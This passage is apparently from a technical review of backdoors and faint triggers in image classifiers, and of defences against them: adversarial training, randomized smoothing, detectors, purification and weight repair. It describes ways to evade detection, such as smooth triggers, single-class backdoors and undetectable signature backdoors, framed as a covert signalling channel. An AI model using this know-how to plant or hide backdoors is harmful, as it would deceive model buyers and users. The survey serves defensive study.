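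Programs can also recognise the protected pictures. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) finds that both tools leave a distinctive trace in a picture's spatial frequencies, which is hard to see but consistently detectable. Glaze raises the whole spectrum smoothly, while Nightshade adds more at low frequencies and causes a sharper rise at the highest. A developer could therefore drop such pictures from the training set. This would defeat Nightshade's purpose but suit an artist who only wanted to be left out.

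### Use outside research

Glaze and Nightshade are the clearest examples of barely visible perturbations in everyday use, but their makers and users are open about what they do. The attacks on commercial captions, the poisoned CLIP models and Phantasia are experiments. None of these is a confirmed malicious use of an invisible image trigger outside research.

That is weak evidence that it has never happened. The papers test attacks that the researchers designed, and do not investigate incidents. A victim might also mistake a successful attack for an ordinary error, since vision-language models often misdescribe unaltered pictures. To confirm a case, an investigator would probably need the altered picture, access to the model, and preferably the original picture.

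## Whether a less sensitive network closes the channel

A faint trigger works only if the network reacts to small changes in a picture, so a less sensitive network should ignore it. Researchers know how to make networks less sensitive, and doing so protects against many faint patterns, but in some experiments it has also made backdoors much easier to plant.

### Training on the worst case

Mądry and colleagues described adversarial training as a maximum inside a minimum:

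minimise over W the average of [ maximum over δᵢ of ℓ(f(xᵢ + δᵢ, W), yᵢ) ]

where no value in δᵢ may exceed the budget ε. The maximum is the loss on picture xᵢ after the most damaging perturbation allowed, and training looks for weights W that keep this worst case small. In practice, the program takes a batch of pictures, holds the weights fixed, and runs a few steps of PGD on each picture. It then updates the weights so that the network does better on the perturbed pictures. The new weights have new weak points, so the program has to compute fresh perturbations for every batch.

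Each PGD step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training takes about six times as much computation as usual with five steps per picture, and about eleven times as much with ten.

In the earlier example, pictures of cats and dogs differ by a faint pattern of one brightness level per value. If the program can change each value by up to two levels, it can reverse this pattern in every training picture. Relying on the pattern then raises the loss, so the network learns to ignore it. Elimadi's toy networks similarly dropped their weak features under attack, which also reduced their superposition.

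### Accuracy under attack

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, which counts any wrong answer as a success for the attacker. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's 186 networks with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust network for each image dataset. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Pictures and budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Clean accuracy of the best ordinary network |
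|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

An ordinary CIFAR-10 network has zero accuracy under this attack, and the network that Mądry and colleagues trained reaches 44.0 per cent, so there has been progress. The newest network in the comparison dates from 2024, and later networks may do better.

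The last column overstates how much robustness reduces accuracy, because the best ordinary networks often differ in design from the robust ones. The robust networks' clean accuracy was on average 7.6 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points lower on ImageNet than that of ordinary networks with the same or a similar design.

All three networks in the table combine adversarial training with *MeanSparse* (2024), a method that changes a network after training. For each channel in a layer, it computes the average value over the training pictures and replaces any value close to that average with the average. If the average is 2.0 and the method flattens everything between 1.9 and 2.1, a perturbation that moves a value from 2.03 to 2.08 has no effect on later layers.

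On CIFAR-10, an attacker who knows the weights can still change the network's answer from right to wrong on about 18 of every 100 pictures. A sender who needs one particular label would probably succeed less often. Zimmerli and colleagues cite work in which robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose with the size of the network and its training set but levelled off near 90 per cent. It levelled off partly because some of the perturbed pictures also fooled people, so their original labels were no longer a fair standard.

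### Defences that only seemed to work

Many published defences were much less effective than adversarial training. In late 2020, RobustBench listed four whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 was between 89 and 94 per cent on clean images, but between 0 and 1.4 per cent under AutoAttack.

A defence can pass a weak test by hiding the gradient without removing the weakness. Suppose a program rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 before classifying the picture. Raising a value slightly then usually changes nothing, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But an attacker can compute a perturbation on the same network without the rounding step, then use that perturbation to push values near a rounding boundary over to the other side.

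AutoAttack reduces this risk by combining four attacks, including one that doesn't use gradients. It can still miss a weakness that an attack tailored to the defence would find. RobustBench accepts such attacks but describes them as too slow and too hard to standardise to run on every network.

### A guarantee from added noise

No number of failed attacks proves that a network is safe. Randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter put into its standard form in 2019, provides a proof for one picture at a time. A program makes many copies of the picture, adds strong random noise to each, classifies them all with an ordinary network f, and returns the most common answer. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. If f gives the most common answer with a probability p above one half, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

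R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can change it. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it.

The formula comes from a simple case in which the boundary between two answers is flat and lies at a distance R from the picture. Noise changes the answer only if it moves the picture more than R towards the boundary, so f keeps its answer with probability p = Φ(R/σ). Solving for R gives the formula. Cohen and colleagues proved that, for a given p, no other shape of boundary can bring a change of answer closer to the picture. With σ = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 and p = 0.99, R is about 0.58.

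The guarantee covers every attack within that distance, and it holds for a poisoned network too. If a trigger is shorter than R, adding it to the certified picture can't change the smoothed answer, and a buyer can check this without knowing what the trigger looks like. But the answer may still be wrong. The program also has to estimate p from a sample, which leaves a small chance of error and can require tens of thousands of classifications for one picture.

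The certified distances are also short. Cohen and colleagues' method certified the right answer for 49 per cent of ImageNet pictures at a distance of 0.5. A change of that size, spread evenly over a picture's 150,528 values, alters each value by about a third of a brightness level. A trigger at the 30 dB limit used by Lin and colleagues moves a picture of the same size a distance of about 12. The method is more useful for small pictures, since the faint colour ripples that Wang, Yao and colleagues added to CIFAR-10 pictures move them a distance of only about 0.5.

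### Poisons inside the budget

Unlearnable examples belong to a wider class of poisons that slightly perturb correctly labelled training pictures to ruin the network's accuracy on ordinary ones. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, proved that adversarial training limits the damage if its budget is at least as large as the attacker's. If x̂ is the poisoned version of a picture x, then

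ℓ(f(x), y) ≤ maximum over δ of ℓ(f(x̂ + δ), y)

because one of the perturbations on the right turns x̂ back into x. A defender who keeps the worst-case loss small on the poisoned pictures therefore also keeps the loss small on the originals, without ever having seen them.

Tao and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255 for both attacker and defender. The table shows accuracy on clean test pictures for four of their poisons. Random guessing would give 10 per cent.

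| Poison in the training pictures | Ordinary training | Training with random noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | 94.3% | 85.2% |
| Perturbed towards a wrong class | 15.7% | 17.3% | 84.2% |
| Perturbed towards the correct class | 61.4% | 63.4% | 86.7% |
| One computed pattern per class, towards a wrong class | 9.4% | 10.5% | 86.4% |
| One random pattern per class | 10.1% | 27.6% | 84.6% |

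Adversarial training almost completely cancelled the effect of the poisons, but it lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points on unpoisoned data. Random noise of the same size hardly helped, so the defence depends on finding the damaging perturbations.

Another experiment by Tao and colleagues shows that the budget determines which cues a network stops using, whether or not people can see them. Each picture had a handwritten digit in one half and a CIFAR-10 photograph in the other, and either half was enough to identify the class. Ordinary networks relied entirely on the digit, so randomising the digits reduced their accuracy to about 49 per cent, no better than guessing between two classes. Adversarial training that let every value change by up to 0.3 didn't help. When the researchers instead trained networks with perturbations that could change the digit completely but not the photograph,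 accuracy with randomised digits rose to between 89 and 91 per cent.

### Triggers outside the budget

In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020), Weng, Lee and Wu report that adversarial training made backdoors easier to plant. Their trigger was a small, visible sticker in the bottom right corner, 3 pixels wide for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 21 for ImageNet. They put it only on pictures from the target class and kept the labels. They give the poisoning rate as 5 per cent of the training examples, but for ImageNet this probably means 5 per cent of the target class, since one class makes up only about 0.1 per cent of the full set.

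| Pictures and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

With 1 per cent of the CIFAR-10 examples poisoned, the attack success rate rose from 15.2 per cent under ordinary training to 88.9 per cent under adversarial training. For a single-pixel trigger, the rate rose from 31.1 to 69.8 per cent. Weng and colleagues also tried a subtler trigger that removed the blue from a small region, and its success rate rose from 33.5 to 72.4 per cent.

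Like PGD, interval bound propagation has this effect. This training method proves robustness by tracking the range of values each layer can produce. With 0.5 per cent of CIFAR-10 poisoned, it raised the attack success rate from 81.8 to 100 per cent.

Weng and colleagues suggest that a robust network relies more on strong, stable features, such as a sticker. NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, also released its reviews. According to the summary review, robust networks do pick up triggers of this kind more readily, but this results from the features they use, and calling it a "trade-off" is confusing. One reviewer thought the analysis of the cause was too preliminary because it rested on an example image.

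The loss function suggests a more specific explanation. When a network already recognises a truck, the loss is low, so training does little to teach it a clean-label trigger as well. In their label-consistent attack, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry overcame this by perturbing the poisoned pictures until they were hard to classify. A defender who uses adversarial training does the same to every picture at every step. This pushes the network harder to use any remaining evidence for "truck", including a high-contrast sticker, which is still clearly visible. If this is right, the effect should be much weaker for relabelled pictures, whose loss is high from the start.

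### How the size and type of perturbation matter

According to *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), several studies, including one by Weng and colleagues, found that networks made robust to certain adversarial attacks may become more vulnerable to backdoors. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with more triggers and perturbation budgets, and found that vulnerability to backdoors can either increase or decrease.

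The earlier result held for a sticker on 0.5 per cent of the CIFAR-10 pictures, with correct labels. The attack success rate rose with the training budget and was still 100 per cent at 12/255. At 16/255 it dropped almost to zero, but clean accuracy had fallen to about 70 per cent. With a cartoon blended faintly into the whole picture instead of a sticker, a budget of 4/255 was enough to stop the attack.

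They also tried a version of adversarial training that moves pixels slightly instead of changing their values, choosing the movement that raises the loss most. The table compares both versions with random changes that reduce clean accuracy by about the same amount.

| Trigger | Training | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker | Ordinary | 94.8% | 100% |
| Sticker | Random movements | 83.7% | 45.0% |
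| Sticker | Adversarial movements | 84.2% | 3.0% |
| Blended cartoon | Ordinary | 94.5% | 98.5% |
| Blended cartoon | Random noise | 86.9% | 56.9% |
| Blended cartoon | Adversarial, 4/255 | 87.2% | 4.6% |

Moving pixels distorts a small checkerboard sticker but not a large cartoon, and adversarial training with this perturbation alone left the cartoon's success rate at about 80 per cent. A defender who doesn't know the trigger would therefore need both kinds of perturbation. In tests on seven triggers, Gao and colleagues' combined version cut the average attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 97.2 to 2.4 per cent, but clean accuracy fell from 94.4 to 81.6 per cent. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy fell by almost 20 percentage points, and one blended trigger still worked 22.9 per cent of the time. The journal version, *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Backdoor Attacks*, concludes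 that the common perturbations protect only against certain triggers.

The perturbation budget explains most of the difference between the sticker and the cartoon. Suppose the blended cartoon changes a typical value by 8 levels. With a budget of 4, training can move a clean picture halfway towards the triggered version and a triggered picture halfway back, so the network can no longer use the cartoon to tell them apart. A black-and-white sticker can change its few pixels by 100 levels or more, so it remains easy to recognise after a perturbation of 8 or 12. This doesn't explain why the sticker failed at 16/255. At that budget, the network may have been fitting all its training pictures less closely, including the 250 with stickers.

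Gao and colleagues also used gradient matching to design a clean-label attack against adversarial training. With perturbations of up to 16/255 in the training data, it succeeded 48.7 per cent of the time on an ordinary network and 2.5 per cent on one adversarially trained at 8/255. The drop is encouraging, but Souri and colleagues had reached 85 per cent on ordinary networks with the same perturbation limit and poisoning rate, so a better version of the attack might also succeed more often against adversarial training.

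### One property or two

A network's sensitivity to small image changes during use differs from its susceptibility to triggers, though the two overlap when the trigger is faint. If no perturbation within a given size limit changes the network's output, a trigger within that limit can't either. Susceptibility also depends on which cues the network learns in training. As fragile cues disappear, the network can become more likely to learn a reliable cue that exceeds the limit.

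A network can also become more susceptible to the sticker without becoming more robust to perturbations. Weng and colleagues gave one CIFAR-10 network extra layers meant to filter out perturbations, but no adversarial training. It misclassified every picture under PGD attack, as the plain network did, yet the sticker's success rate rose from 64.1 to 99.6 per cent.

A low measured sensitivity doesn't rule out a backdoor either. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes backdoors built from digital signatures, which nobody can feasibly forge without a secret key. One of these constructions produces a model whose adversarial examples exist but would take an impractical amount of computation to find without the key, so AutoAttack could fail against the model while the key holder still controlled it. A certificate from randomized smoothing would rule this out,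 but only for image changes within the short distance it covers.

A covert sender may be able to exceed the numerical budget without making the picture look wrong, since ISSBA's noise and a slight warp are hard to see but can both change some values by more than 8 levels. Exceeding the budget isn't enough by itself, because every kind of adversarial training that Gao and colleagues tried easily weakened WaNet's warp. The sender needs a pattern that people overlook and that still works on a network trained against the defender's chosen perturbations.

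## Finding and removing invisible triggers

A defender who can't rely on a less sensitive network can look for the backdoor itself. The methods available depend on what the defender has access to. A company that trains its own network has the training pictures, a buyer may have only the finished weights, and a customer who uses a network through a website has only the pictures they send and the answers they receive. Detection rates depend heavily on the poisoning rate and on how much the attacker controls, so figures from different experiments seldom show which defence is better.

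### Searching the training data

In ordinary photographs, fine patterns are much weaker than broad ones. Doubling the spatial frequency typically cuts a pattern's strength to about a quarter. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (Zeng, Park and colleagues, 2021) examined eight triggers and found that all of them left images with more fine detail than ordinary photographs have. A patch has sharp edges, a second picture laid faintly over the first makes neighbouring pixels less alike, and computed noise often consists mostly of fine patterns.

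One detector is trained without examples of real triggers. Its training data are clean pictures and copies damaged with random blocks, noise, shadows or faint overlays, all converted to spatial frequencies, and it learns to separate the damaged copies from the originals. On triggers it had never seen, it found 98.5 per cent of the altered pictures on average. One of these triggers was noise that Li, Xue and colleagues had shrunk to make it hard to see. The detector found 99.99 per cent of the CIFAR-10 pictures containing this noise, while a similar detector working directly on pixel values found 56.5 per cent.

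The detection rate doesn't include false alarms, but their rate can be calculated from the overall accuracy because half of the test pictures were clean. The detector wrongly flagged about 2 per cent of clean CIFAR-10 pictures and 12 per cent of clean traffic signs. Losing 2 per cent of a training set does little harm, but a system that rejected one in eight ordinary traffic signs would be hard to use.

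The detector also needs clean pictures like the ones it will check. When Zeng and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 and applied it to traffic signs, it flagged about 63 per cent of the clean signs. Further training based on 100 clean signs reduced this to about 17 per cent, but also reduced detection of one blended trigger from 96 to 46 per cent.

An attacker who knows about the detector can avoid fine detail. Zeng and colleagues computed a universal pattern much as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had, but filtered the fine detail out of every update. With 10 per cent of CIFAR-10 poisoned, this smooth trigger succeeded 97.3 per cent of the time, and clean accuracy fell by only one percentage point. Blurring existing patterns succeeded 75.5 per cent of the time and reduced clean accuracy much more. The researchers then trained the detector further on 20,000 pictures, half of them with the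 smooth trigger. Rejecting the pictures it flagged cut the attack's success to 19.7 per cent, but a real defender would first have to guess how the attacker makes smooth triggers.

Two other methods, both from 2018, examine how a network represents the pictures rather than what the trigger looks like. The defender first trains a network on the suspect data. Activation clustering then takes all the pictures with one label, collects the numbers the network computes for them in its last hidden layer, and splits these into two groups. If the "truck" class contains relabelled dogs that carry the trigger, the network can classify a picture as a truck from either its wheels and cab or the trigger, so the poisoned pictures tend to form a small group of their own.

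Spectral signatures finds the direction in which the representations of one class vary most, and removes the pictures that lie farthest along it. If a share p of the class is poisoned and the trigger shifts the representation by a distance D, the poisoning adds

p(1 − p)D²

to the variance in the trigger's direction. Suppose that D is 10, the natural variance in that direction is 1, and the largest natural variance in any other direction is 4. With 10 per cent of the class poisoned, the variance in the trigger's direction rises to 10, and the method finds it. With 1 per cent poisoned, it rises only to about 2, and the method removes unusual trucks instead.

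Both methods therefore work best when the attacker has poisoned a large share of one class and the network represents the poisoned pictures differently from the clean ones. A clean-label attacker can weaken both conditions. In attacks such as Sleeper Agent, the training data don't contain the trigger, so a defender would have to find the perturbations that train the network to respond to it.

### Examining the finished model

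Someone who buys a trained network can try to reconstruct the trigger from its weights. Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, assumes that a backdoor offers an unusually easy way to turn pictures of any class into the target class. For each class t, a program searches for a pattern p and a mask m, which sets the pattern's opacity at each pixel, so that the network labels

(1 − m) × x + m × p

as t for clean pictures x from the other classes. The program also penalises large masks. If one class needs a much smaller mask than the others, the program reports it as the likely target of a backdoor.

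For a solid patch of 3 × 3 pixels, the opacities add up to 9. A trigger that brightens a whole CIFAR-10 picture by 8 levels needs an opacity of about 0.06 at each of 1,024 pixels if the picture is mid-grey and the pattern white, which adds up to about 64. An ordinary class might need no more than that, since a crude piece of a truck covering 60 pixels could make the network classify many pictures as trucks, and the real target class would then no longer stand out. A warp doesn't fit the formula, because the change at each pixel depends on the neighbouring pixels. Zeng and colleagues accordingly describe reconstruction methods as ineffective against smooth triggers.

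The assumption doesn't fail for every faint pattern. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) ran several detectors on the same CIFAR-10 networks. Neural Cleanse found the backdoor every time when the trigger was a faint chessboard covering the whole picture, but only 26 per cent of the time when it was WaNet's warp. This is probably because Neural Cleanse doesn't have to recover the trigger itself. Suppose a network adds up its response to a chessboard that changes 1,024 pixels by 3 levels each. Changing about 24 pixels by 127 levels would produce the same total, so a small, high-contrast piece of chessboard could also activate the backdoor, whereas a warp has no equivalent small piece.

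In many such detectors, a class distinctive enough to stand out even in a clean network can hide a weak backdoor in another class. Yang and colleagues wanted to solve this problem. Suppose a network computes two numbers for each picture, and only the trigger affects the second. The weights for "cat" are 3 and 0, and those for "truck", the attacker's target, are 2 and 1. If a detector looks for the pair of numbers of length 1 that gives each class its highest score, the scores are 3 for "cat" and about 2.2 for "truck", so "cat" looks more suspicious. If the detector may not use the first number, which ordinary pictures use, the highest scores are 0 for "cat" and 1 for "truck".

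In a deep network, the method uses ten clean pictures per class to learn which internal features normally identify that class, then penalises the search for using those features. It can be added to many existing detectors, including MMBD, which doesn't assume a patch because it searches for any input that gives one class the largest possible lead. The first row of the table shows how often each detector correctly cleared a network with no backdoor. The other rows show how often it both found the backdoor and named the right target class.

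| Trigger and poisoning rate | Neural Cleanse | Neural Cleanse with penalty | MMBD | MMBD with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 72% | 70% | 86% | 96% |
| Visible patch, 0.1% | 90% | 100% | 82% | 92% |
| Faint chessboard, 0.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| WaNet's warp, 5% | 26% | 54% | 90% | 88% |
| Label-consistent attack, 5% | 0% | 4% | 30% | 76% |
| Reduced number of colours, 1% | 0% | 18% | 0% | 36% |

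Each figure comes from ten networks tested five times, so small differences mean little. The improvement on the label-consistent attack is large, but the combined method still missed most networks whose trigger was a reduced number of colours.

All these attacks used about the lowest poisoning rate at which they still worked well, which makes them harder to detect than the attacks in most published tests. Another detector, UNICORN, had reportedly found 95 per cent of visible-patch backdoors when 5 per cent of the data was poisoned. In this test, with 0.1 per cent poisoned, it found 54 per cent.

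A sender can make the channel considerably harder to detect by using a backdoor that works only on pictures from one class, such as cats. With the same warp and a poisoning rate of 5 per cent, MMBD with the penalty detected 88 per cent of the backdoors that worked on every class but only 20 per cent of those that worked on a single source class. Yang and colleagues also tried adding the trigger to some correctly labelled pictures from other classes, which teaches the network to ignore it there. For a visible patch that affected one source class, this reduced detection from 96 to 70 per cent.

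An attacker who knows about the penalty might build the trigger from the target class's own features. The researchers tried this with pieces of a dog's face as the trigger for "dog", and their method still found at least 90 per cent of the backdoors. The method also did well against Adaptive-Blend, an attack designed to defeat methods such as activation clustering by making poisoned pictures look like clean ones to the network.

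### Cleaning each picture

A defender without access to the weights can still change every picture before the network receives it. Compression removes many fine triggers, but the broad trigger designed by Qiao and colleagues survived it much better. The defender could add random noise instead, but a pattern that covers a large picture is hard to mask. In the earlier example, where the trigger moves each of 150,528 values by one level, the network's total response was nearly eight standard deviations above chance. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 50 levels would make the photograph very grainy but reduce this figure only to about 5.5. Real networks add up faint patterns less efficiently than this, but such strong noise would also badly damage their accuracy on ordinary pictures.

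*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* analyses a defence that classifies noisy versions of each input, much like randomized smoothing. The defence can neutralise a backdoor without finding it, but the defender has to know how large the trigger might be. An attacker who learns how much noise the defender adds can prepare a larger trigger, or one that changes fewer values but changes each of them more.

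Diffusion-based purification is meant to repair the damage that cleaning does to a picture. A program degrades the picture enough to destroy the trigger, and a diffusion model then fills in plausible detail. Because the model learned from ordinary pictures, it is unlikely to put the trigger back. ZIP is one method that works this way. In *Beyond Small Patches*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) compare ZIP with ShrinkPad, which shrinks the picture and pads its edges, and with their own method, TRIM.

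TRIM uses a separate network to divide the picture into regions. It replaces one region at a time with plausible background and sends each version to the classifier. If the prediction changes, TRIM treats that region as part of a trigger. It then replaces all such regions at once. TRIM needs only the classifier's predictions, so it also works on a network somebody else runs. It fills in the replaced regions with a diffusion model for larger pictures and a simple fill-in program for small ones. The table shows averages over five attacks with triggers of 3 × 3 pixels and 10 per cent of the training data poisoned. ImageNet-10 is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

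| Defence | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, ImageNet-10 | Clean accuracy, ImageNet-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9% | 91.9% | 78.5% | 81.6% |
| ShrinkPad | 8.8% | 73.3% | 38.4% | 63.0% |
| ZIP | 35.2% | 80.2% | 42.6% | 61.5% |
| TRIM | 3.8% | 85.8% | 5.1% | 76.8% |

Individual results varied widely around these averages. On CIFAR-10, ZIP reduced the blended trigger's success rate to 3.6 per cent but left the label-consistent attack's at 88.2 per cent. One of the five ImageNet-10 attacks had succeeded only 10.5 per cent of the time without any defence, about the rate expected from guessing, so its low figures cannot be used to judge the defences.

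These results are good evidence that TRIM can remove small triggers, but they don't show that it can remove a faint pattern spread over a whole picture. Replacing a tenth of the picture leaves nine-tenths of such a pattern in place, and TRIM skips any region that covers more than a quarter of the picture, because that region probably contains the main subject. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also tested triggers that vary from picture to picture. These still succeeded 16.3 per cent of the time, more than any other type they tried. TRIM is also slow, taking nearly six seconds for each reconstruction with the diffusion model.

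### Repairing the weights

A buyer who has the weights and some clean pictures can try to remove a backdoor without first reconstructing its trigger. The simplest repair is fine-tuning, or training the network a little further on clean pictures. But if the neurons that detect the trigger hardly respond to clean pictures, this training barely changes them. Fine-pruning therefore removes the neurons inactive on clean pictures before fine-tuning the rest. It should work well on a network like Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign classifier, in which some groups of neurons were active only when the sticker was present. It fails if the network uses the same neurons for the trigger and ordinary objects.

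Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, try to reconstruct the change that the trigger causes inside the network, rather than the trigger's pixels. Let zᵢ be the numbers that the network computes for clean picture i just before the class scores, and wₖ the weights for class k. For each class k, they find the shortest vector s that satisfies

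(wₖ − wⱼ) · (zᵢ + s) ≥ 0, for every picture i and every other class j

leaving out a constant for each class. Adding s to the representation of any of the clean pictures then makes the network choose class k. Training on poisoned pictures moves the target class's boundary closer to the other classes, so this vector is unusually short for the target. It also closely resembles the average change that the real trigger causes. The defender then fine-tunes the network to give every clean picture its correct label both with and without s added.

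They compared this with eight other repairs. The table shows four of the nine, all applied to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 10 per cent of the training data poisoned. Each repair used clean pictures equal in number to 5 per cent of the training set. FT-SAM fine-tunes the network in a way that keeps the loss low even if the weights change slightly, and SAU fine-tunes it on adversarial examples.

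| Repair | Success of visible patch | Success of blended trigger | Success of WaNet's warp | Average over six attacks | Average clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 93.7% |
| Fine-pruning | 100% | 14.0% | 0.8% | 19.6% | 93.5% |
| FT-SAM | 2.8% | 4.5% | 1.3% | 2.0% | 92.9% |
| SAU | 1.3% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 1.1% | 90.0% |
| Iwahana and colleagues | 10.9% | 1.7% | 0.5% | 2.4% | 92.2% |

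A trigger that people can't see isn't necessarily harder to remove. Fine-pruning almost eliminated the warp but had no effect on the visible patch.

The new method did not perform best overall in this comparison, although its published summary describes it as outperforming existing defences. It was, however, more consistent than some of the other methods. On traffic signs, the average attack success rate was 2.4 per cent after repair with the new method, compared with 34.1 per cent after FT-SAM and 0.1 per cent after SAU. On CIFAR-10 with the larger ResNet-50, the new method had the lowest rate, at 1.7 per cent.

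The method assumes that only one class is a target. To find it, the program compares the lengths of the vectors for all the classes, and on CIFAR-10 it flags any class whose vector is at least two standard deviations shorter than average. If one of the ten vectors is short and the other nine are equal, the short one lies three standard deviations below the average. If two are equally short, each lies exactly two below. If three are, each lies only about 1.5 below, and the program misses them all. An attack that targets every class, such as IU, may leave no unusually short vector to find. Iwahana and colleagues leave networks with several target classes to future work.

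### Other patterns that activate the same backdoor

Researchers usually call a repair successful if the original trigger stops working. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, argue that this test is too narrow. Their argument starts from the average shift that the trigger causes in a network's internal representation:

d = average representation of triggered pictures − average representation of clean pictures

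During poisoning, the network learns to raise the target's score sharply when the representation shifts in the direction of d. The original trigger is only one way to cause this shift. A network such as ResNet-18 reduces the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture to 512 numbers, so many different pixel changes can have nearly the same effect on those numbers. A repair may stop the original trigger from causing the shift but leave the target's score just as sensitive to d, in which case any other pattern that causes the shift would still work.

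There is good evidence that several patterns can activate one backdoor. In their label-consistent attack, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry trained networks with a faint trigger and then activated the backdoor with a much stronger version of it. A similar effect may explain why Neural Cleanse succeeded with the chessboard. Defenders can benefit too, because they can expose a backdoor by finding any pattern that activates it.

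To test whether backdoors survive repair, Abad and colleagues used a version of PGD that pushes each picture towards the target label and its representation towards d. They tried it on networks repaired by two published methods, NAD and BAN. After NAD, the original triggers succeeded only 7 to 10 per cent of the time, but the new patterns succeeded 63 to 85 per cent of the time. After BAN, the new patterns succeeded 74 to 87 per cent of the time. (The paper's introduction gives a figure above 90 per cent.)

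These rates are weaker evidence than they seem. The attack computes a separate pattern for each picture and can change every value by up to 32 levels. A targeted attack of that size usually works on an undefended network, whether or not it has a backdoor. In Nakkiran's experiments, ordinary PGD with a quarter of that limit produced the chosen label 99.6 per cent of the time on an unpoisoned network. Abad and colleagues steer the representation towards d because they recognise that an attack might succeed without using the backdoor. But finding a pattern that produces this shift doesn't prove that poisoning made the network sensitive to that pattern.

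In another experiment, adding increasing amounts of d directly to the representations of 100 pictures in an unrepaired network raised the average probability of the target class from about 7 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. This shows that d affects the network's answer, but moving a representation towards any class would probably raise that class's score.

Nobody has yet applied the same repair and the same attack to a network trained only on clean data. If the attack succeeded less often on that network, the difference would measure how much of the backdoor survived the repair. Without that comparison, the size of the problem is unknown, but the argument is still a good reason not to trust a repair just because the known trigger has stopped working.

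Repairing a network makes signalling harder, even if alternative patterns survive. Before the repair, the sender could add one fixed trigger to any picture. Afterwards, the sender needs the repaired network's weights, or a good surrogate for the network, and must compute a new pattern for each picture. A single alternative pattern that worked on many pictures would remove this obstacle, but Abad and colleagues leave the search for one to future work.

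### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some backdoors are provably undetectable, meaning that no program that runs in a reasonable time can distinguish the backdoored network from one trained honestly. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* considers a customer who pays an untrusted firm to train a classifier. The firm returns a network and keeps a secret key, which lets the firm slightly alter any input so that the network changes its answer. In the paper's example, a bank orders a classifier for loan applications, and the firm sells applicants small changes to their details that guarantee approval.

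In one of the two situations the proof covers, the customer can send the network inputs and read its answers but can't examine its weights. The firm can then add a backdoor based on digital signatures to any classifier. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the altered network and the original disagree. Someone who intercepts many activated inputs still can't make a new one, which would be useful for a covert channel.

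In the other situation, the customer has the weights and the training data. The firm runs the standard training program on honest data and tampers only with the program's random numbers. The proof applies to a method called random Fourier features, and a similar result holds for a simple kind of network with one hidden layer. Like much of cryptography, the proof assumes that no efficient program can solve certain mathematical problems.

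These results show that a trainer with enough control can build certain backdoors that no efficient program can find. They don't cover backdoors made in other ways, so ordinary poisoned models may still be detectable. Somebody who poisons a few hundred pictures on the web doesn't choose the random numbers used in training or add a signature check to the network. The victim's own training program builds the backdoor, usually without hiding the traces. The paper cites spectral signatures as a reason to think that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably be detectable. Its stronger proof also doesn't cover the deep networks that most image classifiers use.

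The theorem matters most to people who buy a finished model from a supplier they don't trust, because such a model could pass every test and still contain a backdoor. Fine-tuning may not help either, since the supplier can design the signature backdoor to survive it. But a backdoor that nobody can detect may still be easy to disrupt. In the loan example, the signal could be in the last digits of the requested amount. A signal in the last digits of an image's pixel values would also depend on exact values, so ordinary JPEG compression would probably destroy it.

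The paper also suggests checking the training instead of the model. The firm would have to prove that it ran the agreed program with random numbers it could not choose. Such proofs currently take much more computation than the training. They also suit only customers who already know which program to run, but many customers pay a supplier to decide that for them.
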